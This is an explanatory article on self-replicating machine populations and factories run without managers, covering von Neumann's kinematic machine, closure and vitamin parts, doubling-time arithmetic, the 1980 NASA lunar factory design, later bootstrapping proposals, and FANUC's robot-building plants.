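# Self-Replicating Machine Populations and Factories Run Without Human Managers

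## What is a self-replicating machine population, and how does it differ from an automated factory?

A self-replicating machine population is a set of machines and factories that together can make more of every machine in the set, though no single machine copies itself. Samuel Butler imagined machines that breed other machines in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build a copy of itself from loose parts. *Artificial Living Plants* (Moore, 1956) proposed a machine that would build a copy of itself from sea water, sand and air. Much of the engineering work since then has concerned space, where human labour is expensive. On Earth, the idea is relevant to how far factories could run and multiply without people.

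Discussions of automation often run together a factory without workers, a factory without managers and a system that copies itself.

A lights-out factory, or dark factory, runs with nobody on the floor. Engineers use the term for a single shift as well as for a whole plant, so it includes a machine shop that cuts metal overnight from blanks the day shift loaded. People still choose which parts to make, order the metal and come in when a tool breaks.

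A factory without human managers may still have many workers. Managing a factory means deciding what to make, which inputs to use, what order to work in, what standard to meet, and what to do when something goes wrong. In a furniture factory, for example, software could accept orders, buy timber, set the day's schedule and reject bad chairs, while a hundred people cut and glue the wood by following instructions on screens.

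A self-replicating system makes more of its own machinery, though people may work throughout it. The world's industry is an example. Its steelworks, toolmakers and chip plants together make the equipment for more plants like them, and millions of people work in them. Freitas and Zachary (1981), whose paper came out of a NASA summer study of a self-copying factory on the Moon, note in passing that "manned machine economies can also self-replicate." By contrast, a lights-out plant that makes shampoo bottles runs without workers on the floor but will never produce a second plant.

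### Von Neumann's kinematic machine

Von Neumann wanted to know what logical organisation a machine needs in order to reproduce. His first answer was a thought experiment, the kinematic machine, so called because it moves parts about. The philosopher Arthur Burks, who edited von Neumann's unfinished manuscripts, described it step by step in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata* (1969). This account follows his, with some details from *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004).

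The machine floats on a lake among an unlimited supply of loose parts. There are fewer than a dozen kinds: switches and delays for computing, girders for the frame, a sensor that recognises other parts, an artificial hand that moves them, a part that welds and a part that cuts. The machine carries a tape made of girders joined in a zigzag chain. An extra girder at a joint stands for 1, and a bare joint stands for 0. The tape uses this code to store a full description of the machine, excluding the tape itself.

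1. The machine reads from the tape which part comes next.
2. The hand picks up a part that has drifted within reach, and the sensor tests it. A switch passes on a signal, for instance, and a girder does not. If the part is the wrong one, the hand drops it back into the lake and picks up another.
3. The machine welds the right part into place and reads on, until a second machine floats beside it, complete except for a tape.
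4. The machine builds a new tape out of girders and copies its own tape onto it, joint by joint.
5. It attaches the new tape to the offspring and switches the offspring on.

Von Neumann gave the same scheme in symbols. He split the machine into a builder A, which builds any object from its description; a copier B, which duplicates any description; and a control unit C, which runs A and B in turn and joins the results. If φ(X) is the description of X, then A + B + C, carrying the tape φ(A + B + C), produces another A + B + C carrying the same tape. None of the three units can reproduce alone. In his lectures the machine copies the tape before it builds the offspring, and in a later manuscript it builds first, but either order works. If the tape also describes another object D, the machine makes a D along with each copy of itself. This matters for manufacturing because D can be a useful product.

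The machine has to use its tape twice, reading the instructions "first as commands to be obeyed, and then as data to be copied," in the words of Eric Drexler, an engineer whom Freitas and Merkle quote. If it only copied the tape, it would end up with two tapes and no offspring. If it only followed the instructions, the offspring would have no tape unless the description also covered the tape, and therefore a description of the description, and so on without end. In von Neumann's second version of the machine, drawn on a grid of cells, the plan of a machine that fits into a rectangle of n cells takes up at least 2n + 12 cells, so the plan cannot fit inside the machine. Copying solves this problem because a copier of fixed size can duplicate a tape of any length without interpreting it.

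Von Neumann thought that a machine that tried to copy itself by inspecting its own body, without a tape, would probably fail. Inspection means probing each part and watching the response, and a working machine changes when it is probed, while a tape does not. He did not prove that direct copying must fail, and Freitas and Zachary mention later designs by Laing in which a machine has two halves, each able to examine and rebuild the other. The tape is probably best regarded as the simplest known method, not the only one.

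Von Neumann concluded that a machine above some threshold of complexity can make others as complex as itself, or more so. Below the threshold, machines can only make simpler machines, so each generation is simpler than the last. An old argument held that this was true of all machines, because a machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes. Von Neumann guessed that the threshold lay in the millions of parts, but said he had no good estimate.

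The argument leaves out most of what a factory does. The machine finds its parts already finished in the lake. Von Neumann set fuel and energy aside for later, and, as Taylor and Dorin point out in *From Idea to Reality*, he gave the machine no means of maintaining itself. He acknowledged that by starting from ready-made parts he had "thrown half of the problem out the window", perhaps the more important half. His proof removes a logical objection to self-copying machines but does not address whether anyone can afford one.

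### Why the unit is a set of factories

Von Neumann also warned that a careless choice of parts makes reproduction trivial, as when the "parts" floating in the lake are nearly whole organisms. Likewise, a robot that bolts together two finished arms, a finished controller and a finished battery has, in a sense, made another robot, but the difficult manufacturing took place in the plants that made those parts.

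The number of machines needed grows quickly when we trace how those parts are made. The arm needs motors and gearboxes, the gearboxes need hardened steel and grinding machines, and the grinding machines need motors, bearings and controllers of their own. No one robot could carry all this equipment. A large enough collection of plants might hold it, because the supply chains loop back on themselves. A grinding machine that finishes gears for robots can also finish gears for another grinding machine. Long before anyone had built a robot, Butler wrote that we are wrong to treat a complicated machine as a single thing, when it is really "a city or society" whose members have many parents instead of two. Taylor and Dorin similarly ask, in *Self-Reproducing Machines*, whether a large group of different machines could together build a copy of each of its members.

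Freitas and Zachary wrote in 1981 that nobody knew the minimum size of a self-sufficient "machine economy". In the design process they described, the designer lists every part that the system cannot make, adds a machine to make it, and then has to find a source for the new machine's parts. If each round adds fewer missing parts than the last, the system can eventually make all of its own parts. They thought that the terrestrial economy as a whole does so.

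### Five behaviours

Freitas and Zachary distinguish five things that a self-replicating system may do.

In production, a system turns useful input into useful output without changing itself, as every working machine does. In replication, it makes a complete copy of itself. In growth, it increases its own mass through its own actions and to the original design, as when a factory builds a second casting hall like its first. In evolution, it becomes more complex in structure or function by adding, removing or altering its own subsystems. In repair, it works on itself without changing the number of units, their designed mass or their complexity, as when it replaces a worn bearing.

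An ordinary automated factory does the first of these and little else. People extend, redesign and repair it. A machine population would have to repair itself and either replicate or grow. It would not need to do both, because a factory that keeps expanding multiplies its output just as surely as one that builds a copy of itself.

Evolution is the behaviour designers have been least sure they want. Freitas and Zachary use the word to include deliberate redesign, but evolution can also happen by accident. In von Neumann's scheme, a random error in the part of the tape that describes the product D produces a changed D, which every later generation inherits. An error in the description of the builder, the copier or the control unit usually leaves the offspring sterile. Moore doubted that the ability to mutate was a benefit and preferred exact copies, at least at first, in case the machines developed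 undesirable characteristics.

### Closure and vitamin parts

Real systems fall somewhere between the shampoo-bottle plant and full self-replication. Closure measures where a system falls in that range, as the share of what it needs to copy itself that it can supply. Freitas and Zachary divide closure into matter, energy and information, which need to be measured separately because a system can supply most of one and little of another.

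Matter closure is the share of its materials and parts that the system obtains and makes itself. Energy closure is the share of its power that it generates in a form its machines can use. A system has full information closure when it directs all the work of copying itself, without outside design, planning or supervision.

A vitamin part is a small part that the system cannot make and must import, such as a computer chip. The name comes from nutrition, because the body needs small amounts of vitamins that it cannot produce. Freitas and Zachary give microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments as likely examples, which are light to ship but hard to manufacture. Even a population that makes everything except its chips stops multiplying soon after the chips stop arriving.

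The same two writers describe how information closure could vary while the machinery stayed the same. Workers on Earth might steer every operation of a lunar factory by remote control, so the factory would copy itself materially but take all its direction from outside. Or an on-site computer might handle routine work under human supervision, or run everything. A factory without managers has partial information closure, since software runs the existing plant, but full closure also covers the design and construction of the next one.

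A system with complete closure would still take in ore and sunlight and give off waste heat, but it would fetch the inputs and manage these flows without human help.

### Doubling time

Doubling time is the time that a machine population, or its output, takes to double. If a population starts with N0 machines and doubles every d years, then after t years it numbers

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/d)

A population of 1,000 machines that doubles every year grows to 32,000 in five years. An ordinary factory that starts with 1,000 machines in stock and makes 1,000 more each year brings the total to 6,000 in the same time.

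This contrast was central to Moore's proposal, which Freitas and Merkle consider the first known suggestion of a practical use for self-replicating machines. Moore's "artificial living plant" would sit on the seashore, draw its materials from air, water and sand and its energy from sunlight, and build copies of itself for people to harvest. He conceded that an automatic factory would be far simpler to design. But a factory produces goods at a constant rate, whereas one artificial plant that doubled yearly would become more than a billion in 30 years. He therefore proposed comparing designs by their doubling time, after allowing for machines lost to breakdowns and storms, and was willing to accept inefficient processes if they kept the machine simple. He considered a doubling time of six months or a year a great success, and a machine that doubled no faster than money at compound interest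 a poor investment.

The formula assumes that d stays constant, which is true only while there is enough material, energy and space. Moore noted that without such limits his plants would fill the oceans and the continents. d is also the doubling time of the whole population. A factory that assembles a robot every hour does not give robots a doubling time of one hour, because the gearbox factories, chip factories and power stations must double too, unless someone outside the population supplies the shortfall.

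### The human roles in a factory

A factory "without people" may lack any of several kinds of human work. Freitas and Zachary take from Merchant, a manufacturing researcher, a list of seven functions that a fully automatic factory must perform: product design, production planning, the forming of parts, materials handling, assembly, inspection, and the organisation of production information. The list is sound for a plant that already exists and has its inputs delivered, but it barely covers who repairs the machines and omits who makes the inputs and who owns the factory. The table below groups the work by the people who do it.

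| Role | What people in it do | What changes if machines take it over |
|---|---|---|
| Hands | Load machines, move materials, assemble and inspect products | The factory can run lights-out, at least for a shift |
| Repair | Find faults, replace worn parts, restart stopped lines | The factory can stay lights-out for long periods |
| Supply | Extract and refine materials, generate power, make and deliver bought-in parts | Matter and energy closure rise |
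| Design | Work out the form of products, and of the machines and plants that make them | Information closure rises; the system can alter its own kind |
| Management | Decide what to make, with what inputs, in what order and to what standard, and respond when something goes wrong | The factory runs without managers; information closure rises |
| Ownership | Pay for the factory, set its purpose, take its output, sell it or shut it | Nothing in the copying itself |

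Unlike the other rows, the last one does not affect closure. A population could supply all its own parts, power and plans and still belong to a company with the legal right to switch it off.

Factories can automate these roles in different orders. In the 1970s, Ingersoll-Rand ran a production line for hoist and winch parts where a central computer directed up to 16 different kinds of part at once. Software had taken over some of the planning, but three operators and a supervisor still attended each 12-hour shift. The machine-tool maker Fujitsu Fanuc focused on manual work instead. In 1980 it announced a Japanese plant where robots would make other robots with almost no manual work, and it planned to keep 100 supervisory staff there in the first year and a workforce of 200 within five years.

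## What would a factory need in order to copy itself completely?

In the summer of 1980, a team at the University of Santa Clara in California spent ten weeks designing a factory that would land on the Moon and build more of itself. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) published the design for NASA in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, with estimates of the mass, power and computing each part would need. Nobody built the factory, but the design shows how much a plan for a factory that copies itself completely has to cover, and where the team had to guess.

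### The lunar factory

The factory starts as a 100-ton "seed". It lands, unpacks itself over one working year and covers a disc 120 metres across. From then on it makes 100 tons of its own machinery a year, enough for one copy.

The team assumed a copying time of one year and chose a mass of 100 tons for the factory, then estimated the machinery to see whether it would fit. It chose 100 tons partly because four Apollo missions could have carried very roughly that much, and partly because some equipment does not shrink well. For example, the smallest practical acid plant for extracting metals weighs about a ton, and the factory has two.

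Mining robots, which resemble front loaders, dig soil from a ring-shaped pit around the disc-shaped factory. Chemical plants separate the soil into minerals and use hydrofluoric acid to extract the metals and other elements. The fabrication sector casts and cuts these into parts. Robots in the assembly sector store the parts, fit them together and inspect the result. Mobile robots then carry the finished machines to the factory's edge. Meanwhile, the mining robots tip waste into the inner side of the pit, and paving robots melt the ground into basalt slabs with focused sunlight so the factory can spread outwards.

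| Subsystem | Task | Estimated mass (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder network | Tells mobile robots where they are | 1 |
| Paving robots | Lay the floor | 12 |
| Mining robots | Dig, haul, level the ground and tow | 4.4 |
| Chemical processing | Turns soil into pure materials | 15.3–76.4 |
| Fabrication | Turns materials into parts | 0.1–20.4 |
| Assembly | Stores, joins, inspects, installs and repairs | 6.1–7.2 |
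| Central computer | Schedules and directs the work | 2.2 |
| Solar canopy | Supplies power from a roof of solar cells | 22 |
| Total | | 63.1–145.6 |

Estimates of the total mass range from below 100 tons to above it, which the team took as tentative evidence that the factory was feasible. Chemical processing accounts for most of the uncertainty and uses most of the power, 0.38 to 11 of the total 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts.

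The low figure for fabrication, 137 kilograms, cannot include the equipment for making microelectronics. *Appendix 5F*, the NASA study's section on making parts, allows 7 tons and 20 kilowatts for that equipment. Adding 7 tons would not change the total much, but 7 tons is very little for a chip plant. Later designers have disagreed mainly about how to do without one.

The team estimated that the factory's computers would need about 16 billion bits (2 gigabytes) to run the factory and 272 billion bits (34 gigabytes) to hold its description. An ordinary phone now stores more than that. But information closure also requires software that can set up the factory, schedule its work, and find and repair its faults without help, and the team only outlined how such software might be organised.

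### Does the list of parts end?

Each machine that an engineer adds to fill a gap in the design brings new parts of its own. Suppose the first design has N0 kinds of part, and making each kind brings in r new kinds on average. The next round adds rN0 kinds, the one after that r²N0, and so on. If r is below 1, the total is

N0 × (1 + r + r² + …) = N0 / (1 − r)

Starting with 1,000 kinds of part and r = 0.5, the rounds add 500, then 250, then 125, and so on, and the list ends at 2,000. With r = 0.9 it ends at 10,000. With r = 1 every round adds another 1,000 and the list never ends. Small changes in r have a large effect near 1, and raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total to 20,000.

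In a real design, r should fall as the list grows, because a new machine will use screws and shafts that are already on it. Designers can lower it further by standardising parts. Two NASA engineers, von Tiesenhausen and Darbro, argued that the list must end somewhere, because taking apart every machine in existence would yield a finite number of parts, many of them identical. A finite number of operations would make them all, and one machine can often perform several. The argument is sound, but it sets no useful limit on size, because a finite set of machines could still be as large as the world's industry.

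To prove parts closure for the lunar factory, the team would have needed a list of every screw and spring in it, which it expected to take tens of thousands of hours of work. *Appendix 5F* offers a plausibility argument instead. If the typical part weighs 0.1 kilograms, a 100-ton seed has about a million parts. If there are a thousand of each kind, it has about a thousand kinds. Industry uses perhaps 300 distinct ways of making parts, and the team thought that four would do:

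- Plaster casting makes most of the shaped metal parts.
- Laser machining trims, welds and polishes them.
- Vapour deposition lays down thin aluminium sheet for solar cells and mirrors, and for slicing into wire.
- Extrusion draws molten basalt into fibres that insulate the wire.

The estimate of a thousand kinds of parts is the weak point, because it comes from assuming a thousand copies of each kind rather than from a drawing of the factory. The sample list of common parts that the team checked against its four processes includes bolts, pulleys, springs and bushings, but omits gears and ball bearings, which are harder to make.

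### Does the soil contain the right elements?

Materials closure is easier to calculate. The study's measure is the extraction ratio, the mass of soil that the factory must process to get enough of an element for one kilogram of machinery. For element n it is

Rn = On / (En × In)

Here, On is the element's share of the finished machinery, In is its share of the soil, and En is the fraction of the element that the chemical plant recovers. The team set En at 0.93 for every element.

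This example uses an imaginary machine made of 60% iron, 39% aluminium and 1% copper, and the study's figures for the soil of the Moon's dark plains.

| Element | Share of machine | Share of soil | Extraction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 60% | 13.2% | 4.9 |
| Aluminium | 39% | 6.8% | 6.2 |
| Copper | 1% | 0.00144% | 747 |

Suppose the factory processes R kilograms of soil for each kilogram of machinery and takes every element from the same batch. If R is at least Rn, the factory gets all it needs of element n, which contributes its full share, On, to closure. If R is smaller, the element contributes only On × R/Rn. Total closure is the sum of the contributions from all the elements.

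If the factory processes 5 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery (R = 5), it gets all the iron it needs, about four-fifths of the aluminium and almost no copper. Its closure, the share of its materials it can supply itself, is then about 92%. At R = 6.2, closure reaches 99%. To supply the last 1%, the factory would have to process 747 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery, 120 times as much as at R = 6.2, or import the copper.

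The team found the same pattern with realistic lists of materials. It tried three recipes for the factory:

- Its own design, which uses 18 elements, reached full closure at R = 45.
- A 28-element average of the non-fuel minerals that Americans consumed in 1968 needed R = 1,631.
- An 84-element list from American industrial consumption in the 1970s needed R = 2,984.

At these ratios, a 100-ton copy would require digging 4,500, 163,100 or 298,400 tons of soil, depending on the recipe. All three recipes passed 90% closure at ratios between 2 and 14, or 200 to 1,400 tons of soil. The team therefore suggested that it might be cheaper to stop at 90 to 95% and import the rest, unless full independence was essential. If it was, the designer should use as few elements as possible and choose common ones.

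The uniform 93% recovery rate is optimistic for rare elements, because a metal that makes up a few parts per million of the soil is much harder to recover at that rate than iron. A factory on Earth would start from better material, since the copper ore mined here is hundreds of times richer than lunar soil, but the ores it needed would lie in many different places. In either case, the calculation covers only elements, and a factory with all the iron and carbon it needs might still be unable to make a bearing.

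### Can it make enough parts, and fast enough?

Freitas and Gilbreath add three tests that apply at every stage, from ore to finished machine. Qualitative closure means the factory can make every kind of part it contains, quantitative closure means it can make enough of each, and throughput closure means it can make them quickly enough to finish a copy on time. For example, a workshop that needs 1,000 steel shafts a year for its copy passes the qualitative test if its lathe can cut them. It fails the quantitative test if it has steel for only 900, and the throughput test if it has enough steel but takes three years to cut them all.

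The lunar factory's casting robot must prepare moulds for a million parts a year. The team expected a tenth of the robot's one-square-metre casting bay to be usable, which is enough room for about 100 typical parts. The robot therefore has to complete 10,000 batches a year, or one every 52 minutes, which leaves about 30 seconds for each mould. The team considered this feasible because most of the parts would be simple or have a stored pattern, but the schedule allows no time for breakdowns. The equipment for depositing aluminium has to add only 5.7 micrometres of thickness a minute, and commercial equipment in 1980 could already add about 50.

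Adding a second casting robot would relieve the bottleneck, but the factory would then have to make two casting robots for every copy and provide the power and floor space they use. In the team's design procedure, the engineer therefore adds machines until every test passes, then starts again to remove any capacity the factory does not need.

### What imported parts cost

Suppose a factory reaches 96% closure by mass. Each 100-ton copy then contains 4 tons of vitamin parts, the items it cannot make. Growing from one unit to 1,024 means building 1,023 copies, so the imports come to

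1,023 × 4 = 4,092 tons

Total imports would be 10,230 tons at 90% closure and 1,023 tons at 99%. Each doubling of the population requires twice the imports of the one before. In the example, the last doubling takes 2,048 tons, slightly more than all the earlier ones together.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on where the factory is. Each imported ton yields 25 tons of machinery, which is attractive when transport is expensive. In *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* (2016), the Canadian engineer Alex Ellery assumed that delivering a kilogram to the Moon would cost $2 million. At that price, delivering 4,092 tons would still cost about $8 trillion. On Earth, freight is cheap, and the limit would be how fast suppliers of chips and precision gearboxes could expand.

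The 96% in this example is optimistic. Early studies of space manufacturing put closure at 90 to 96%, but for factories that made products other than copies of themselves. Measuring closure by mass also understates the importance of chips, which weigh very little.

### Checking the growth figures

The team claimed that the factory's output could reach about a million tons a year in ten years. This estimate depends on how the units work together, and the published formulas appear to contain two mistakes.

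In simple growth, each unit spends a year building one copy on its own. After a first year for setting up, the number of units N and the elapsed time T in working years satisfy

T = 1 + log2 N

After ten years there are 512 units. Freitas and Gilbreath, and the web draft by Freitas and Zachary, both give the annual output as 100 × log2 N tons. That comes to 900 tons, or less than 2 tons per unit, although each unit is supposed to make 100. The formula should almost certainly be 100 × N, which gives 51,200 tons and matches the study's table.

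In cooperative growth, all existing units work on the next copy together, so N units finish it in 1/N of a year. The printed formula is

T = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

This gives two units after a year and a half. But the first unit spends the first year setting up and then has nobody to help it, so it should need another full year to build the second. The corrected formula is

T = 1 + (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1))

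and the population runs about a year behind the printed figures.

| Working years | Simple growth (tons a year) | Cooperative growth, as printed | Cooperative growth, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,600 | 8,300 | 3,200 |
| 10 | 51,200 | 1.24 million | 455,000 |
| 18 | 13.1 million | 3.7 billion | 1.4 billion |

In the study's table, each working year also takes two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory stops during the two-week lunar night. Reaching the million tons would therefore take about 22 calendar years with the corrected formula and nearly 30 with simple growth.

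Cooperative growth resembles interest that compounds continuously instead of once a year. It shortens the doubling time from one working year to about 0.7 working years if each new machine starts work as soon as it is finished and the factory always has the right mix of machines. Once there are 12,000 units, they would have to complete a 100-ton factory every 43 minutes. Simple growth is probably the safer estimate, although it also assumes that no unit wears out.

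Self-replicating units may also run out of space. Two members of the summer study, Taneja and Walsh, calculated that units packed side by side on a plane can double only for as many generations as each unit has sides. After that the inner units have no room to build, and growth slows from exponential to quadratic. Freitas and Gilbreath replied that roads and a rearranged interior could keep the inner units supplied and useful.

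### Starting below full closure

A factory that never makes its own chips must keep doubling its chip imports as it grows, but including the equipment to make chips from the first day would make the seed too heavy to launch. To avoid both problems, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, proposed sending machines that cannot copy themselves and letting each generation build a more capable one.

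The first set weighs 7.7 tons. It includes small excavators, chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots that people on Earth operate remotely. It can only make poor alloys, so the second generation is cruder than the first and about 2.5 times as heavy for the same work. After that the machinery improves, and the imports shrink:

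1. The first generation arrives complete from Earth.
2. The second needs boxes of finished electronics.
3. The third makes its own circuit boards and simple components but imports the chips.
4. The fourth builds large equipment, including the lithography machines that print circuit patterns on chips.
5. The fifth makes chips.
6. The sixth makes everything.

Metzger and colleagues modelled this in a spreadsheet, with a new generation every two years. In a slow version, people land 12 tons of equipment in total and end up with 156 tons of industry and 60 humanoid robots. In a fast version, they land 41 tons and end up with as much as 40,000 tons of industry and 100,000 robots. When the team removed local chipmaking from the model, the mass that had to be launched grew exponentially, in line with the arithmetic above.

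The results depend heavily on how fast the printers work. The main runs assumed that each printer produced 0.5 kilograms an hour, but commercial machines at the time printed only 0.10 to 0.15. At those speeds a generation could take ten years, so the team suggested printing moulds and casting most parts in metal. Cutting the share of the lunar month with solar power from 70% to 40% also reduced growth more than tenfold. The model leaves out the cost of developing the machines and paying people to operate them from Earth.

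A more basic doubt is whether the fourth generation's robots and tools could build a lithography machine. The spreadsheet balances mass, energy and time, so it treats the machine as a certain number of kilograms to be produced and cannot test whether they could build it. Building one on Earth is difficult and draws on many specialised suppliers, but Metzger and colleagues expected that after a couple of decades of progress robots would build such machines "as easily as human workers build them on Earth". The plan makes the seed much lighter by postponing the hardest manufacturing, but still depends on that manufacturing to succeed.

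The plan has a clear advantage over the 1980 design because no single unit has to copy itself. One laboratory could make chips and ship them to every other site on the Moon. Metzger and colleagues therefore avoided the word "self-replicator" and compared their industry to an ecosystem, in which no species survives alone.

### What people have built

The 1980 team also proposed a series of tests that are useful for judging real machines. In Phase A, a robot assembles a duplicate of itself from finished parts, copies its program into the duplicate and switches it on. The duplicate must then do the same, to show that it has inherited the ability. In Phase B, the robot also makes useful products. In Phase C, it receives only metal bars, sheets and ingots, and must make all the parts, including those of the machines that make parts. In Phase D, it starts from ore and soil.

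Most physical demonstrations belong at or below Phase A. Between 2001 and 2003, Gregory Chirikjian, Jackrit Suthakorn and their students at Johns Hopkins University built mobile LEGO robots that assembled copies of themselves. Freitas and Merkle think these were probably the first mobile self-replicating machines of their kind. The robots met the group's definition of self-replication, "the process of assembling a functional robot from passive components", but they received the components ready-made, so they demonstrated only assembly.

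In 2025 researchers at Columbia University reported robots that grow and repair themselves by absorbing parts from their surroundings or from other robots. The parts are bar-shaped modules that lengthen, shorten and join at their magnetic ends. A damaged robot can take a working module from another. But the robots cannot make new modules, which come with their motors, battery and electronics already inside, so taking modules from other robots leaves the total number unchanged.

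The RepRap (short for "replicating rapid prototyper"), an open-source 3D printer, comes closer to manufacturing. It melts plastic filament and prints the plastic parts of another RepRap. People supply the filament, metal rods, fasteners, motors, electronics and sensors, and then assemble the printer. The RepRap therefore does a little of Phase C, making parts from feedstock, but cannot do the assembly that Phase A requires.

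Simulations have gone further by simplifying the world. *Mechanical Self-replication* (Lano, 2024) designs and simulates six types of small machine that together sort blocks, copy an instruction tape and build more machines like themselves. The machines draw on an unlimited supply of five types of block, one of which already works as a motor and another as a glue dispenser. They float without gravity or viscosity, never rotate, and never break. The model therefore has the same limits as von Neumann's lake.

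### Ellery's case for a simpler machine

Ellery thinks the gap between these prototypes and a complete system is smaller than it looks. He argues that lathes, mills, drills, pumps, excavators and 3D printers are all electric motors in different arrangements, with a frame, some sensors and a control circuit, so a printer that could make a complete motor system from local materials could make almost any machine, including another printer.

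The control circuit would normally need chips. Ellery estimated that a modern chip plant costs about $10 billion and uses around 30 physical and chemical processes. He concluded that a self-copying factory could not include one. He would instead use vacuum tubes, the glass or ceramic valves of early computers, which need only a few materials such as nickel, tungsten and glass. The factory would print small analogue circuits that imitate networks of neurons, each for one task, instead of making a general-purpose computer. His group built a circuit with two artificial neurons that steered a small robot around obstacles.

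Ellery simplifies the materials in the same way. Iron and its alloys provide most of the structure, the tools, the motor cores and even the wiring. The Moon has very little sodium or chlorine, so people would have to send salt for the chemical plants. He welcomes this as a way to prevent uncontrolled copying. *Vertical Closure Constraint for Self-replicating Machines* (2024) extends the approach by treating closure as a limit on the whole chain from raw material to printed component.

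This is a reasonable way to raise matter closure, but it probably lowers information closure. Colossus, the wartime British codebreaking computer, had 2,400 tubes, whereas the 1980 team wanted billions of bits of computing to run its factory. A few printed neurons can keep a vehicle away from rocks, but planning the production of a million parts is a much larger task. Ellery allows for some supervision from Earth but notes that people could not closely supervise a fast-growing population. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, accepts that a self-replicating probe would need a sufficiently capable AI, and it is hard to see how a factory without chips could build the computers to run that AI.

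His estimates of the seed's mass have also varied. The 2016 cost example used a 1-ton seed, while *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration* (Ellery, 2024) proposed a 10-tonne seed.

The best test so far is the motor. In the Space.com article *Self-Replicating 3D Printers Could Build Moon Bases, Fight Global Warming*, Ellery expected to have a fully functioning printed motor within a few months and thought the electronics would take much longer. The motor also took longer than he expected. *Experiments in 3D Printing Electric Motors* (Ellery, Elaskri and colleagues, 2025) reports a working direct-current motor with a rotor printed from a commercial plastic filament that contains iron particles, printed permanent magnets, and coils built up from layers of copper. It performed poorly because the team could not pack the copper densely enough. The magnets also depart from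 the lunar plan, since Ellery wrote in 2016 that the Moon has too little of the rare-earth metals needed for high-performance magnets.

Ellery and colleagues regard their printed motor as a significant step towards a machine that can build anything. They showed that a printer can produce each of a motor's main parts, but they printed the parts separately and assembled them by hand. A self-copying machine would have to do the assembly itself.

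## How much of the work of building robots do robots do today?

Robots have assembled other robots commercially since 1981. At the best-documented plants, robots now do most of the machining and much of the repetitive assembly, while people handle delicate assembly, some inspection and the faults that stop a line. Robots' share of the work is hard to express as a percentage because companies seldom publish how many people work in a plant, even when they publish how many robots it can make.

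### FANUC's plan and its results

The Japanese company FANUC opened its robot-making plant near Mount Fuji in January 1981. Japan's trade ministry had already supported a study of an unmanned factory from 1973 to 1976, according to Freitas and Merkle. In the planned factory, ten people would replace about 750, and the factory would eventually be able to reproduce itself.

FANUC set itself more modest targets. It expected annual output of robots and other equipment to rise from about $70 million to $300 million over five years as its staff grew from 100 to 200, which would raise output per person from $0.7 million to $1.5 million.

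The night shifts came close to the plan from the start. *Brother Robot*, a May 1981 newspaper article by Cooper, reported that staff were present for only eight hours a day and that one employee watched the robots on video cameras the rest of the time. A spokesman told Cooper that FANUC had already developed a robot to replace that employee. The replacement seems to have taken longer than the spokesman implied. In August 1983 The Christian Science Monitor reported that the factory ran at times with one person on the floor, and in 1987 Fortune's *Japan's Robot King Wins Again* reported that a single controller at a screen still supervised the night-time machining.

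Early figures for FANUC's output conflict. In 1981 Cooper put it at 350 robots a month, but in 1983 the Monitor reported that FANUC was about to double its output to roughly 185, which implies it was then making about 90. The 350 may have been a target or included other machines.

By 1987 FANUC had more than 400 robots at its Mount Fuji complex, and its chief executive, Seiuemon Inaba, told Fortune that the robots slightly outnumbered the production workers. The complex employed 1,700 people, so about 1,300 of them were research engineers, administrators and salesmen. The company's sales that year were about $800 million, or around $2 million for each production worker, which beats the 1980 target. Sales for each person at the complex were only $470,000, less than a third of the target. The apparent success of an automated factory therefore depends heavily on which staff we count. Both sales-per-person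 figures are rough, because the dollar had fallen steeply since 1980 and the sales are those of the whole company.

Fortune also described a "fully automated" plant that used 130 robots to assemble 18,000 electric motors a month. It still employed 70 people, a tenth of the number a conventional plant would have needed.

Much of the saving came from redesigning the products. FANUC's engineers cut the number of parts in a motor controller from 1,070 to 573 and removed all the cables, which are hard for robots to handle. Robots could then assemble the controller in 6 minutes instead of 90. People did this design work before the robots could take over the assembly.

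It is unclear whether the original robot plant paid for itself. Freitas and Merkle cite Toth-Fejel, another writer on self-replicating machines, who claimed that the plant failed economically, closed, and was "reborn" in April 1998. FANUC as a whole was very profitable in the 1980s, and the history in its *Integrated Report 2025* (2025) lists neither a closure nor a reopening, though companies often leave such things out. In the 1998 version, a robot with two arms, a three-dimensional vision sensor and six force sensors assembled smaller robots and corrected for parts slightly out of place.

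### "Thirty days unattended" and "fifty robots a day"

Articles on lights-out manufacturing repeat the claims that FANUC's robots build 50 robots a day and that its factory can run for 30 days without supervision. *Lights-Out Manufacturing* (2021), published by the American trade association AMT, gave both figures as current. Machine Design's *Barely There* attributes them only to "one estimate".

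The earliest dated source for the 30-day figure appears to be a June 2003 article by Christopher Null and Brian Caulfield on CNN's business website. RCR Wireless, a trade publication, also traces the figure to a CNN article from that year, and repeats a remark by Gary Zywiol, then a FANUC vice president, that the plant was "lights out".

The 30-day figure probably began as a claim about machining. FANUC lists among its 2002 milestones the practical use of robot cells that could run unmanned for 720 hours, or 30 days. In such a cell, a robot loads blanks into machine tools and removes the finished parts. The milestone does not mention assembling robots or running a whole factory.

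Even the 720-hour figure is uncertain. Freitas and Merkle cite a June 2002 FANUC announcement about a robot cell that could machine unattended for 72 hours. Either one of the numbers is a typo or FANUC was describing two different systems. FANUC has since repeated the larger number in several publications, but has not said how often a cell runs unattended for a month.

The figure of 50 robots a day, or 1,500 a month, is plausible for 2003 but far too low now. In June 2024 FANUC (2024) put its capacity at 7,400 robots a month at its headquarters and 8,000 at Tsukuba, or about 510 a day in total. Actual output can be well below capacity. At the time of the International Federation of Robotics notice *FANUC produces 750,000th robot*, the company was making about 8,000 a month, or some 270 a day, though it could have made 11,000 a month.

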